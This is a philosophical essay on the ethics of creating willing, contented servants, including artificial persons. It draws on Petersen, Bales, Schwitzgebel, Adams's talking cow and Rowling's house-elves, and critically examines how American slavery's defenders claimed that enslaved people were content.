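# Why an engineered happy slave disturbs us

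## The reaction and the two ways of explaining it

An engineered happy slave is a being that someone has made, from the start, to want to serve others, and that is content with doing so. Many people feel that making or keeping such a being is badly wrong, even after they hear that it doesn't suffer. The idea has its roots in fiction. Karel Čapek took the word "robot" for his play *R.U.R.* from a Czech word for drudgery or forced labour, and the play's robots eventually rebel against their human masters. Petersen points out in *Designing People to Serve* (2011) that nearly all robot stories since then have relied on the same tension between people's desire for such servants and their guilt about what the servants' lives would be like. That guilt seemed to be about the servants' misery, but much of the discomfort remains even when the slave is happy. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers have argued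 about whether this discomfort deserves any weight.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the best-known fictional example, the keepers of the servile Delta caste show babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, so that no love of nature will distract them from work. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, remarks that this is not a clean thought experiment, because giving babies electric shocks is wrong whatever they grow up to want.

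So take a plainer case. The doorbell rings, and on the step stands what looks like an ordinary adult. A workshop finished it yesterday. It begs the householder to own it and put it to work. (Mark Walker's robot nanny, in a 2006 paper, makes much the same entrance.)

We stipulate that the servant's desire to serve is real, with no contrary desire underneath it. Bales defines a willing servant this way, which rules out someone who serves for a wage or to escape punishment. We also stipulate that the servant is really content, is about as intelligent as a human, will never be asked to do anything immoral, and has no earlier self that wanted something else. The last condition matters a lot. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends only servants designed from scratch, and takes it as uncontroversial that rewriting an existing person's desires to make them servile is wrong.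 *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes the same distinction using an imagined AI called Emma, whose makers cannot create her wholeheartedly willing from her first moment. It argues that even if creating willing servants were fine, that would not settle her case. Real AI systems might be like Emma, since training can change desires that a system already has. Bales notes this problem but does not address it.

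Other details remain open, and people tend to fill them in without noticing. We know that the being asks for an owner, but not whether anyone may own it, whether it could leave if it changed its mind, or who gets the money. The philosophers who discuss such servants usually choose the gentlest answers to these questions. Bales assumes that the servants could leave at any time, though they never will. Petersen thinks that nobody can own a person, whatever they are made of, and suggests that a family might pay to have a robot created much as it pays an obstetrician, without gaining any property rights. Someone who imagines the servant being sold and locked in is reacting to a different case from the one these philosophers discuss.

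### Four judgements that run together

"That's wrong" can mean at least four things here.

One explanation of the reaction is that the being is badly off. Its contentment rules this out only if being content is all there is to doing well. Bales holds that autonomy, roughly governing one's own life by desires that are one's own, is a central good of a life well lived, so a joyous servant could still lack something important. Bales suggests that the joy might even be a further harm, because happiness is an unfitting response to having lost one's autonomy.

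The reaction can mean that making the being was wrong. Of the four judgements, this is the only one Bales sets out to defend. It is also the strangest, because the being would not otherwise have existed, so its makers can't have left it worse off. Philosophers call the puzzle of who is wronged in such cases the nonidentity problem. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as some lies and broken promises are.

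It can also mean that using the being is wrong, which is a judgement about the householder. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2024) gives the Kantian version: persons have an absolute right not to be used as mere means, and creating artificial persons only to serve our ends would use them in that way, so we must not create them. The argument moves from using to making in one step, and I think most readers would accept that step. But someone could consistently believe that nobody should have built the being and that somebody should now let it in. Even if the workshop acted wrongly, the being is on the doorstep and wants only to serve, and Petersen argues that it would be unethical simply to deny such a being its aims.

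Lastly, it can mean that a person who would want such a servant has a bad character. This could be true even if the being did not count morally for its own sake. Kant thought that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. Petersen describes writers who argue similarly that robots don't matter, but that people should treat them as if they did, for people's own sake. Schwitzgebel (2025), surveying the literature in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, includes a related objection to the makers, that creating servile beings displays the vice of manipulativeness.

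"But it's happy" is a reply to the claim that the being is badly off, but a very weak reply to the other three judgements. Likewise, we can't learn how the servant's life is going from an argument that the householder is becoming callous.

### Human and person, servant and slave

Being a person is different from being human, which is a matter of biology. A person here is anyone with moral standing like that of a typical human, whatever their species or material. Petersen traces the distinction to John Locke and illustrates it with E.T., who shares none of our DNA but would matter as much as we do. The being on the step looks human and is a person by stipulation, so nobody can dismiss the case by saying that it's only a machine.

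Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person. Most of the debate about artificial minds turns on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a different route, from the political philosopher John Rawls, on which persons are beings with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. On this view a being could be a person without being sentient at all. The paper also argues that persons deserve more than sentience alone would earn them, and this bears directly on the happy slave. Contentment might be everything that a merely sentient creature could ask for and still fall short of what a person is due. (Does a being have a conception of the good if its whole idea of a good life is somebody else's convenience? Defenders and critics of engineered servants would probably split on that straight away.)

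The word "slave" is harder to define because authors use it for different things. Servitude is a life of work for another's ends, whether or not anyone owns or forces the servant. Authors disagree about what slavery adds to servitude.

Petersen thinks slavery also requires force. A slave has to work against their own will, so a willing servant cannot be a slave. Petersen grants that slavery is wrong for any person, and that if a servant reasoned its way out of its desire to serve, compelling it to continue would be slavery. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, defines slavery by ownership instead. Despite the title, Bryson wants robots to be owned servants but explicitly not owned *people*, and adds that it would be wrong to build robots to which we owed personhood. Schwitzgebel requires neither force nor resistance, and holds that a person designed to put themselves below others,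 who therefore can't even want freedom, is already a slave, and more deeply enslaved than any planter in the American South could have hoped for.

On Petersen's usage, the being on the doorstep is not a slave and won't become one while it stays willing. If ownership is the test, it becomes a slave when the householder says yes and the ownership takes effect. On Schwitzgebel's usage, it was already a slave when it left the workshop. Much of this is a choice of words, and that choice shouldn't settle the moral question either way. Arguing that it's wrong because it's slavery assumes that what makes ordinary slavery wrong is present here. Even if the being's willingness means it isn't a slave, that doesn't show that the arrangement is all right. Bales avoids the dispute by pointing out that a willing servant needs neither an owner nor a threat, then asking what could still be wrong with creating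 it.

### Detection or error

Petersen wrote the best-known defence of engineered servants, but admits to sometimes being unable to shake the feeling that something is ethically fishy. Petersen doesn't know what this feeling is. It might be like the fear of a transparent bridge that one knows is safe, or it might be the beginning of a better objection than anyone has yet produced.

If the reaction is the beginning of an objection, people who recoil at the being on the step are detecting something morally important that remains even when we stipulate that it wants to serve and is content. This might be, for example, damaged autonomy or a lack of self-respect, meaning that the being fails to recognise that its own interests count as much as other people's. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* adds that the makers give a willing servant no chance to reflect on its values and change them.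 Schwitzgebel trusts the reaction so much that he argues anyone with egalitarian leanings should find a world of masters and self-abnegating slaves revolting, and should keep that verdict even if that means giving up a favourite ethical theory.

The rival explanation is that the reaction is a discrimination error, in which people respond to something human-like as if it were human even though the difference matters morally. This could happen in two quite different ways.

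One explanation is that we read hidden suffering into the being. A human who begged a stranger to own them would almost certainly be desperate or terrified of someone, and it is hard not to hear the being's plea the same way. Petersen warns against assuming that an engineered servant must be discontented deep down just because a human would be, and suspects that people confuse it with the more familiar victim of brainwashing, whose own desires lie buried. Within the thought experiment, this is a factual mistake, since the stipulations rule out suffering. But if a company really delivered such a being and announced that it was happy, a buyer would have good reason to wonder whether that was true.

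The other explanation is that we are applying a rule made for humans to a case where the reasons for it don't hold. There are excellent reasons never to accept a human's offer to be your servant for life with no way out. Such a life would crush their other desires, they might change their mind, and people usually make such an offer because they have nowhere else to go. If those are the only reasons, and none of them applies to the engineered being, then the rule doesn't cover it. Bales, who thinks that creating willing servants is wrong, takes seriously the possibility that autonomy matters only because of some facet of human psychology or culture, or that an artificial being needs different things to be autonomous. Bales doubts this, holding that a certain kind of agency calls for respect in whoever has it.

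Someone who misapplies a rule can fully believe that the being is content and still object, without being wrong about any fact. So discomfort that comes from mistakenly imagining suffering should fade as people accept that there is none, while discomfort that comes from a misapplied rule should persist. But discomfort at a real wrong would persist too, so persistence alone can't show whether people are misapplying a rule or judging correctly. To find out, we have to ask what the rule is for, which is a question in ethics rather than psychology.

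### What a debunking argument can do

The claim that the reaction is an error has a familiar shape. A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because of where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets it out in two premises:

- *Causal premise:* a certain process explains why someone holds the belief.
- *Epistemic premise:* that process does not track the truth.

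The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Kahane's everyday example is a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable. Her love explains her opinion and would have produced it even if he had done the opposite, so her opinion is not evidence that he behaved well.

For the being on the step, the causal premise would be that its humanlike appearance and pleading lead people to judge that making or keeping it is wrong. The epistemic premise would be that these features are irrelevant to whether making or keeping it is wrong.

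Showing what caused a belief is not enough to debunk it, because true beliefs have causes too. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who wanted to reject those views would still have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons. To establish the causal premise, the debunker must also show that nothing that tracks the truth contributed to the belief. A human face, for example, may make people notice a wrong that they would have overlooked if the slave were a talking laundry bin.

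The epistemic premise is no easier to establish. Things that look and plead like humans nearly always are humans, with human needs, so in daily life the response is about as reliable as moral responses get. The debunker has to show that it fails in this case. If people are reacting to suffering they have imagined, the stipulations are enough to show that. If they are misapplying a rule, the debunker must first argue that the features they are responding to don't matter morally, which is the point in dispute.

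A successful debunking argument shows only that someone isn't justified in believing that the servant's creation was wrong. It doesn't show that the creation was permissible, and as Kahane notes, there may be other reasons for the same belief. Debunking is most effective against a belief that rests only on an intuition, so it matters that Bales offers arguments about autonomy as well as an appeal to how the case strikes people. But these arguments help only to the extent that they don't rest on the same intuition. If someone arrived at a principle by starting from the suspect reaction, debunking that reaction also undermines the principle.

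Both sides' views can be questioned by pointing to what causes them. Petersen distrusts gut reactions because they have a bad record, especially towards people who differ from "us" in skin colour, religion or sexual orientation. Bales replies that instinctive sympathy has also helped to drive many of the moral revolutions people are now glad of. The belief that happy servants are fine also has an obvious suspect cause, because it would be extremely convenient. Petersen acknowledges this, noting that intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for human slavery, and that anyone able to build willing servants would have a strong incentive to find reasons for that too.

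## The animal that asks to be eaten and the house-elf

Douglas Adams joked about that kind of convenience in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a comic science-fiction novel. Four travellers sit down to dinner, and the waiter asks whether they would like to meet the Dish of the Day. A large cow-like animal comes to the table and recommends its own shoulder, braised in white wine sauce. It says its rump is good too because it has been exercising and eating plenty of grain. It also suggests its liver, since it has been force-feeding itself for months.

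Arthur Dent, who comes from Earth, is horrified and says it would be heartless to eat an animal that is inviting him to. Zaphod Beeblebrox replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur says that isn't the point, then that maybe it is, then that he isn't going to think about it, and asks for a green salad. The animal disapproves. It says it knows many vegetables that object to being eaten, which is why somebody bred an animal that wanted to be eaten and could say so. Zaphod orders four rare steaks, and the animal goes off to shoot itself, promising to be very humane. When the steaks arrive, Zaphod and Ford Prefect eat at once, Trillian hesitates and then joins in, and Arthur feels ill.

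Saunders and Harding (2012) point out in *Eat me* that Arthur's reaction is odd. He eats meat, and he seemed ready to eat this animal until it spoke, yet he balks at the only one that has given him permission.

### Zaphod's comparison

Someone can accept Zaphod's ranking and still think both acts are wrong. The philosopher Taliaferro (2010) takes roughly this position in answering a reader's question about Adams's cow. If killing cows for food is wrong, Taliaferro says, breeding them to want it makes no difference, just as it would be wrong to have a child for its organs even if someone had engineered the child to want that. Wanting something sometimes matters a lot. If I want you to take my coat, you haven't robbed me. But the cow has no choice about what it wants, so Taliaferro doesn't think it is exercising any freedom. Eating it would still be "less worse" than eating an unwilling cow,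 because doing so at least doesn't go against its preference.

I'm less sure that the cow's desire is suspicious because the cow didn't choose it. Hungry people don't choose to want food either, and we don't discount their hunger for that reason. The cow's desire is more likely suspicious because it is a desire to die, or because it came from people who wanted to eat the cow.

The ranking also matters only if the diners are going to eat one animal or the other, and Arthur has asked for a salad. The salad is a better choice than either animal unless, as the willing animal jokes, vegetables object to being eaten too. In that case, every other dish on the menu has an unwilling victim, and the willing animal is the best choice.

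Even the ranking is doubtful, because the breeders gave the animal both a desire to be eaten and a mind that can plan months ahead and argue about ethics. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, argues that death is generally a smaller loss for an animal than for a person, partly because animals have few desires about their own future, and that persons have a right not to be killed which animals lack. If that's correct, making the animal clever enough to consent may also have made killing it much worse. Zaphod is clearly right that it's better to eat this animal than an equally clever one that begs to live, but it's far from clear that it's better to eat this animal than an ordinary cow.

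### The act of breeding it

Zaphod's argument starts at dinner, when the animal already exists. NHSEB's *The Cow at the End of the Universe*, a discussion case for an ethics competition, asks whether eating this particular cow differs morally from creating more like it. I think it does. The cow wants most of all to be eaten, and that is a reason to order the steak. But that reason didn't exist before anyone bred the cow, because there was no cow with a desire to satisfy.

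McMahan makes this point about humane farming, whose defenders often say that the animals would never have existed if nobody had planned to eat them. McMahan replies that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence, so creating animals can't serve their interests. He imagines a world that strictly limits births but allows some extra people, on the condition that doctors will painlessly kill them at fifty for their organs. Killing them would clearly be wrong, even though their lives would be well worth living and they would otherwise never have lived. If creating someone justified killing them, parents would be justified in killing their children.

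In Adams's scene, though, the animal shoots itself, so nobody at the table kills it. McMahan discusses a similar case, in which animals have genes that make them die in good health at the age when their meat tastes best. Nobody would have to act against these animals' interests, and McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with creating them. Creating people who drop dead at fifty with healthy organs still seems wrong to McMahan, who can't say exactly why. It doesn't seem to violate their rights, because nobody has a right to the possibility of living past fifty. Perhaps it uses them for the sake of others, but that objection might not apply if surgeons took organs only from people who had freely agreed. McMahan also doubts that the inequality between these people and everyone else is bad enough to explain why creating them seems wrong.

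So McMahan has a firm judgement and no satisfactory reason for it. A debunker could say that we are applying a rule against killing to a case where nobody kills. Or there may be a good reason that nobody has found yet.

First Things' *The Pig That Wants to Be Eaten* (2010) approaches a similar case by asking what a pig's purpose is. If a pig has a natural purpose that requires it to stay alive, its wish to be eaten keeps it from fulfilling that purpose, and eating it is wrong even though it chose to be eaten. If its purpose is to be eaten, its wish matches its purpose. This doesn't settle much about an engineered animal, because we would first have to know whether breeders can give an animal its purpose.

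Petersen defends making people who want to serve, but calls Adams's case of the willing cow "probably impermissible". Petersen also says it would be wrong to design people who crave tasks that are dangerous to them. So someone can object to creating such an animal without objecting to creating every willing servant.

### What Arthur is reacting to

Adams combines several things that might each disturb us. The animal is going to die, people will eat it, it is cheerful about both, it talks, and its body isn't human. Other versions of the story separate some of these.

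The pig that First Things discusses comes from the philosopher Julian Baggini. In his story, Max, a vegetarian of forty years, sits down to a plate of sausages and chicken. The sausages are made from Priscilla, a talking pig who had told him how much she looked forward to being eaten, and the chicken is from a bird engineered to have no awareness. Max feels a twinge of nausea, which might be a vegetarian's reflex or justified distress. Because both meats are on his plate, it's hard to know which one he is reacting to.

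In Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, "ChickieNobs" are headless growths that produce chicken breasts and feel no pain. Jimmy, the main character, finds them horrible at first but later eats almost nothing else. In *Margaret Atwood's ChickieNobs* (2010), a philosophy teacher's first reaction is that eating ChickieNobs would be fine but eating Adams's willing cow would not. A ChickieNob is at least as revolting as the cow, but eating it wrongs nobody. The teacher's reaction is only one person's, but it shows that people can find something disgusting without objecting to it morally.

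The animal's ability to talk and reason is therefore enough to disturb Arthur, even without a human appearance. This matters for the debunking argument because talking and reasoning are much better evidence of a mind than a human face is. Someone who reacts to them may still be wrong about whether the animal is being mistreated, but isn't fooled by its looks.

Schwitzgebel also imagines a case without the meal, in which a being with a human-like mind is built to destroy itself while testing the temperature of a can of soda. He finds this similarly jarring, even if we stipulate that it's a very cheap way to make a good thermometer. So being eaten can't be essential to what disturbs us, though this being still dies for something trivial.

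Schwitzgebel also suggests that the cow's willingness might make the case stranger. He and Zaphod could both be right, although their views sound opposed. Willingness makes eating the animal less bad, because the diners aren't overriding what it wants. It can also make the breeding worse, because someone deliberately produced a being that doesn't see that its life is worth more than a dinner. Arthur may be unable to decide whether Zaphod has addressed the point because Zaphod is talking about the eating, while Arthur is looking at the result of the breeding.

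### The house-elf

The house-elves in J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels are small magical servants who cook and clean for a household without pay. Unlike the animal that asks to be eaten, they don't have to die to serve. Most of them seem happy, and talk of freedom offends them. They disturbed some readers from early on. In *The House Elves*, a message to a children's literature mailing list, Edinger (2000) called them one of the most unsettling parts of the fourth book.

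Hermione Granger, Harry's friend, is appalled too, and founds the Society for the Promotion of Elfish Welfare. According to HP Lexicon, a reference site, she had wanted to give it a longer name, to protest the "outrageous abuse" of magical creatures and call for a change in their legal status. Neither complaint is about the elves' liking for housework. Few students join, and the elves want nothing to do with it. Hermione starts trying to free them without their agreement by knitting hats and socks for them to find, since a gift of clothes sets an elf free.

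Some readers explain the wrong much as Hermione's title does. They think creating house-elves is evil because the elves suffer and can't do anything about it, and that their liking for chores is irrelevant. An elf feels pain and anguish, but it can't defend itself, demand better treatment or leave, and its happiness depends entirely on one family. Anyone who made such a being would have made a perfect victim for an abuser. On this view, a servile robot that didn't suffer would be a completely different case, and so would Adams's animal.

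This explains a lot about Dobby, the first elf we meet. We can remove the bad features one at a time to see how much else it explains.

Dobby's owners, the Malfoys, abuse and neglect him. MuggleNet's *Wizarding WReform* notes that conditions for the elves in the kitchens at Hogwarts, Harry's school, are clearly better than in private mansions and easier to supervise, but that Hermione is horrified anyway. She has some reason to be, because an elf whose master is kind today may have a cruel one tomorrow and can do nothing about it. Philosophers call this domination, meaning that someone has unchecked power over you whether or not they use it. Kind masters can also do harm by accident. In *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, Dobby goes without sleep to carry out a task for Harry, who never asked him to stay awake.

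Black Nerds Create's *Happy Slaves in Science Fiction* describes Dobby as magically wired to punish himself when he goes against his family's wishes. A servant with no contrary desires would not need this mechanism. But Dobby defies the Malfoys to warn Harry of danger, and later he boasts about earning wages. He was never a willing servant in the sense that matters here, so we don't need a special theory to explain why his treatment disturbs us. The other elves, who find Dobby embarrassing, are much closer to being willing servants. Removing the punishments would give us better reason to believe them when they say they are happy, because they could say otherwise without being punished.

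**Dependence.** The right to leave might not be enough to protect every elf. Winky, another elf, is devastated when her master frees her by dismissing her, and Pottermore's *Big personalities of the rather small house elves* calls this trauma. Bales assumes that willing servants could leave at any time. This could mean only that nobody would stop them, or also that they could live well afterwards. Winky has only the first kind of freedom. According to McMahan, someone who creates a vulnerable and dependent being arguably takes on duties to care for it, and so can't simply abandon it. McMahan has farm animals in mind, but the point seems to apply to Winky too. MuggleNet's proposal is better than only letting elves leave, because it would give them safe places where they could tidy as they pleased and nobody would require anything of them. To avoid depending on unpaid labour, these places couldn't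 rely solely on elves.

Now imagine an elf that nobody hurts or compels, that could be happy doing something else, and that spends its days cleaning other people's kitchens because it loves to. The explanation based on suffering without exit gives us no reason to object to this elf. I think most of the discomfort then goes away. We don't usually feel that something terrible is happening when a human volunteer enjoys washing up.

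But some discomfort may remain, perhaps because of how the elf came to exist. Pruss (2026) raises the Kantian objection to creating persons as mere means, and thinks it holds even if we create a person to live their own free life. If so, no improvement in the elf's conditions would make creating it permissible.

I doubt this explains most of the reaction. Pruss's argument applies to making a completely free elf as well as to making Dobby, but the discomfort seems to shrink a great deal as the elf's life gets better. Pruss could still be right, since people could mostly fail to notice the wrong.

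It would help to consider an elf that nobody made. Rowling doesn't explain where house-elves came from, and MuggleNet wonders whether they were once the helpful creatures of folklore and wizards took advantage of them. In British folklore, a brownie does the housework at night, and few people find this sinister. Unfortunately for the test, a brownie also takes offence easily and leaves. It differs from a house-elf both in having no maker and in not being servile, so we can't tell which difference matters. (Another conjecture is that a mind almost like ours, but slightly off, is disturbing in itself.)

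The remaining discomfort might also come from history, because defenders of American slavery said that slaves were contented. We can accept that most elves in the novels like their work, since Rowling wrote them that way, but the defenders of slavery were talking about real people. Sanchez (2007) thinks it is hasty to take offense at the elves just because the same claim about humans would be offensive. Sanchez defends imagining creatures that desire servitude, now that nobody seriously claims this about any group of people, but grants that the political significance would have been very different in 1860.

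## The contented slave in the defence of American slavery

In the 1850s, the claim that a whole people liked being slaves was a serious political argument. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, wrote in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that the slaves of the South were "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He based this on their supposed comfort. He claimed that children, the old and the sick got food and clothes without working, and that the men worked an average of nine hours a day in good weather, had Sundays and holidays off, and slept soundly because their master did the worrying. A free labourer, he argued, earned barely enough to feed a family and began to worry when his work ended. Owners had a motive to look after their slaves because they had money invested in them. In *Sociology for the South* (1854), Fitzhugh had gone further, calling dependence the only condition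 in which people can feel affection for each other.

Like Zaphod's defence of the steak, this argument compares two options, and it has the same weakness. Even if factory workers were as badly off as Fitzhugh thought, that was a reason to help them. He also infers the slaves' happiness from their hours and rations, and quotes no slave who confirms it. By "free" he means free from care, but a horse in a good stable would also be free in that sense. Fitzhugh more or less invites this comparison when he asks why employers shouldn't have to look after their workers as they do their horses and hounds.

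Defenders of slavery who claimed that slaves were happy had to explain why some ran away. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), the physician Samuel Cartwright attributed escape to a mental illness he invented, drapetomania. He thought owners caused it, either by cruelty or by treating slaves as equals. A slave whose master was kind, met his physical needs and kept him submissive would, he claimed, be "spell-bound" and unable to leave. If a slave sulked, Cartwright advised the owner to find and remove the cause, but he favoured whipping if there was none. He also described a second disease, which overseers called "rascality", that supposedly made slaves break tools, spoil crops and seem not to feel punishment.

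These diagnoses let defenders of slavery explain away any sign that slaves were unhappy. A slave who stayed was said to be content, one who ran away was ill, and one who worked badly had a different illness. Myers (2014), in *Drapetomania*, describes Cartwright as using science to manufacture consent among enslaved workers. But Cartwright's advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that slaves were content. If they had been happy to serve, their owners wouldn't have needed to exact awe from them or forbid them to visit the neighbours at night.

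### Why slaves said they were content

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, explained in his 1845 autobiography why people who asked slaves about their masters nearly always heard good reports. He told the story of Colonel Lloyd, a planter who owned so many people that he didn't know them by sight. Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked whom he belonged to and whether the colonel treated him well. The man, not recognising him, said no. Two or three weeks later, an overseer told the man that Lloyd was selling him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master, and he never saw his family again. Some owners also sent spies to find out what their slaves thought. Slaves therefore learned to say that they were content and that their masters were kind.

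Fear wasn't the only reason slaves spoke well of their masters. Douglass couldn't remember ever calling his master unkind, and he didn't think he had exactly been lying, because he was comparing his master with other slaveholders. Slaves from neighbouring plantations even fought over whose master was richer or stronger. So a slave could sincerely call his master kind and mean only that he was kinder than other slaveholders nearby. A visitor who wanted to think well of slavery could easily mistake this for approval of slavery itself.

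In the North, Douglass met people who took the slaves' singing as evidence that they were happy. He thought no greater mistake was possible. Slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, he wrote, and singing relieved them as crying does. The songs were confusing because the singers might put the saddest words to the most joyful tune. Douglass adds that he didn't understand the songs himself while he was a slave. Asking the people involved is therefore not a reliable way to settle the matter, because they may not yet have found the words for their own unhappiness.

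Douglass's owners also misread him. In August 1838, three weeks before the day he had set for his escape, Douglass found work in a shipyard and began bringing his full wages every Saturday to Hugh Auld, in whose house he lived. After the second week, Auld was so pleased that he gave him twenty-five cents. Douglass worked steadily to avoid suspicion, and he supposed that Auld had never thought him more satisfied.

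Douglass thought an owner could make a slave truly contented, but only by damaging him. "To make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one," he wrote. The slave had to lose the ability to see anything inconsistent in slavery and come to feel that it was right. Douglass's owners seem to have held a similar theory. Thomas Auld told him to make no plans for the future and to rely on his master for happiness. Thomas's brother Hugh stopped his own wife from teaching Douglass to read because he thought it would make Douglass discontented. Douglass learned anyway and, as Hugh had predicted, became discontented, to the point of envying slaves who didn't think about their condition. He also found that he wanted freedom more whenever his treatment improved, although Cartwright had promised owners that good treatment would keep slaves from leaving.

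The being on the doorstep is supposed to be content and about as intelligent as a human, which would be impossible if Douglass's observation that only a thoughtless slave can be content applied to every possible being. But Douglass was writing about humans, who want things that slavery denies them and will notice this if they think about it. A workshop might build someone who could think about servitude all day and still like it. So his observation is a good reason to doubt that any particular servant is content, but it doesn't prove that a contented and thoughtful one is impossible.

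### What slaves did

Running away is better evidence than talk because it was dangerous. House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, quotes an estimate from John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger's *Runaway Slaves* (1999) that perhaps one or two thousand people a year reached freedom in the North after 1830. Tens of thousands more ran off each year to the woods, swamps and towns of the South. Diverse's review of the book puts the number of runaways at 50,000 a year by 1860. House Divided also retells the book's story of a South Carolina family of five who hid in the woods near their plantation for three years, trading at night with people still enslaved there. A white mob eventually killed the parents. The three children gave themselves up, along with a fourth born in hiding.

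The 50,000 runaways were only a little over one in a hundred of the nearly four million slaves in 1860. Staying is weak evidence of contentment when people who leave can lose their families or their lives, so these numbers would give a defender of slavery little support for saying that the others were happy where they were. Douglass believed that thousands more would have escaped if it hadn't meant leaving their friends.

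The Civil War came close to testing this, because it gave enslaved people somewhere to go. In *Episode 7* of The Civil War Monitor's podcast, the historian Amy Murrell Taylor says that at least 500,000 people probably fled slavery during the war, many of them women, children and elderly people. The first reached army lines within days of the attack on Fort Sumter that began the war. Taylor found that flight depended mostly on whether US forces were close enough to reach, and that the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 didn't set off a mass flight. About one slave in eight left, and many of them must have seemed content to their owners a few years earlier.

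Some histories still portrayed slaves as contented long after abolition. Ulrich B. Phillips described something like an idyllic homestead in *Life and Labor in the Old South* (1929), and The New York Review of Books notes that most textbooks still had kindly masters and contented slaves in the late 1950s. Kenneth Stampp then documented widespread resistance. But in 1959, as *Sambo Thesis Revisited* recounts, Stanley Elkins argued that "Sambo", the docile and childlike slave of folklore, had been a real personality type. He did not intend this as a defence of slavery. He compared plantations to Nazi concentration camps and thought they had made adults dependent in much the same way. Digital History's *Historiographical Essay on Slavery* describes much of the later scholarship as a rebuttal of Elkins that shows how slaves resisted, made accommodations and built communities.

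Wyatt-Brown (1988), in *The Mask of Obedience*, thinks historians shouldn't let the richness of slave culture distract them from the psychological damage of slavery. He gives the example of Abd-al-Rahman Ibrahima, a West African ruler's son whom a Natchez farmer bought in 1788. Ibrahima refused to work, ran away after several whippings, and came back weeks later when he saw that his situation was hopeless. According to local legend, he knelt in front of the farmer's wife and placed her foot on his neck. Wyatt-Brown interprets this apparent surrender as a ritual that helped Ibrahima control his despair and keep his self-regard. Other slaves accepted their low position and felt ashamed, and still others played Sambo shamelessly for what they could get. These attitudes could mix in one person, and an observer would have had a hard time telling which of them led a slave to kneel.

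### A learned suspicion

This history suggests a simple explanation of why the engineered happy slave disturbs us. The people who said slaves were happy were usually making money from slavery, and the claim was mostly false, so we have learned not to believe it.

A slave's claim to be content is weak evidence that he is. A statement is evidence for something only if people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one slave in ten really is content, that every contented slave says so, and that nineteen in twenty of the others say so too because they are afraid. Then about 10.5 percent of those who say they are content really are, compared with 10 percent of all slaves, so asking them has told us almost nothing. A slaveholder's claim that his slaves are content is even weaker evidence, since he may have fooled himself as well.

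But in the thought experiment the slave is happy by stipulation, not by anyone's report, so discomfort that is only disbelief is misplaced there, just as imagined suffering is. Someone might sensibly keep the disbelief anyway. Courts exclude confessions that police obtained by threats, even though some are true, because admitting them would encourage more threats. Refusing to accept happiness as a defence of servitude could be a similar policy. It would give us a reason not to let people build happy slaves, without showing that the being on the doorstep is badly off.

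Outside a thought experiment, someone would have to check whether the engineered slave was content. Historians could compare what American slaves said with what they did when nobody was watching, what they wrote after they escaped, and what they did when an army came near. These checks work because slaveholders had limited control over their slaves' minds. Lloyd could punish a man for giving the wrong answer, but he couldn't choose the man's answer in advance. A workshop could build a being that says it is content and stays when the door is open, whether or not it feels content, so neither its words nor its staying would tell us much about what it feels.

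Some checks would still be worth making. Somebody other than the seller could interview the being where complaints carry no penalty, tell it about other ways to live, and see whether it still wants this one. If people understood its mind well enough, they could also check whether its reports depend on what it feels. The workshop should have to say in advance what would count as discontent. Otherwise it could follow Cartwright's example and treat every request to leave as a fault to be repaired, until it had only servants who never ask to leave. Even with these precautions, nobody could be as sure of a real servant's contentment as we can be in the thought experiment.

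### When the contentment is real

But if some slaves really were content, as Elkins's theory allows, we might say that their contentment shouldn't count because slavery caused it. Philosophers have tried to explain more precisely what is wrong with desires formed this way.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Frustration changes the fox's mind without its noticing, and without it weighing the evidence or deliberately trying to want less. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He distinguishes it from learning partly by what happens when the option comes back. If the branch dropped, a fox that had merely adapted might want the grapes again, but one that had tasted them and found them sour wouldn't. Elster was criticising the idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies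 people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does it no harm, but only because keeping it away has changed what it wants.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. People who have long been deprived often come to terms with their deprivation and take pleasure in small mercies, so a survey of their pleasures or desires will understate it. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily safety and control over one's own life. One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who put up with a violent husband for years because she thought the beatings, though bad, were part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum notes that while the fox gave up a desire it once had, many such people may never have wanted the thing at all, because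 of a lifetime of habituation.

This difference matters for the engineered being. It had no earlier desires and never learned to stop wanting any option, so its love of service isn't an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Elster's test doesn't work here either, since offering the being other careers would not bring back a desire for them. Nussbaum's approach does apply, because we can ask what the being is able to do without asking where its desires came from. If it can't leave or decide anything for itself, it lacks something important however cheerful it is. But her list describes a good *human* life, and we would need an argument that a being with very different desires needs the same things.

 

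Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders who use any of these theories not to assume that deprived people who accept bad terms have damaged minds, and so stop listening to them. Often such people want something better and are accepting the best terms they can get. In 1838, for example, Douglass asked to hire out his own time, under an arrangement that required him to pay Auld three dollars a week and cover his own board, clothes and tools. He called it a hard bargain but wanted it as a step towards freedom, so an observer who concluded that slavery had warped his desires would have misunderstood him.

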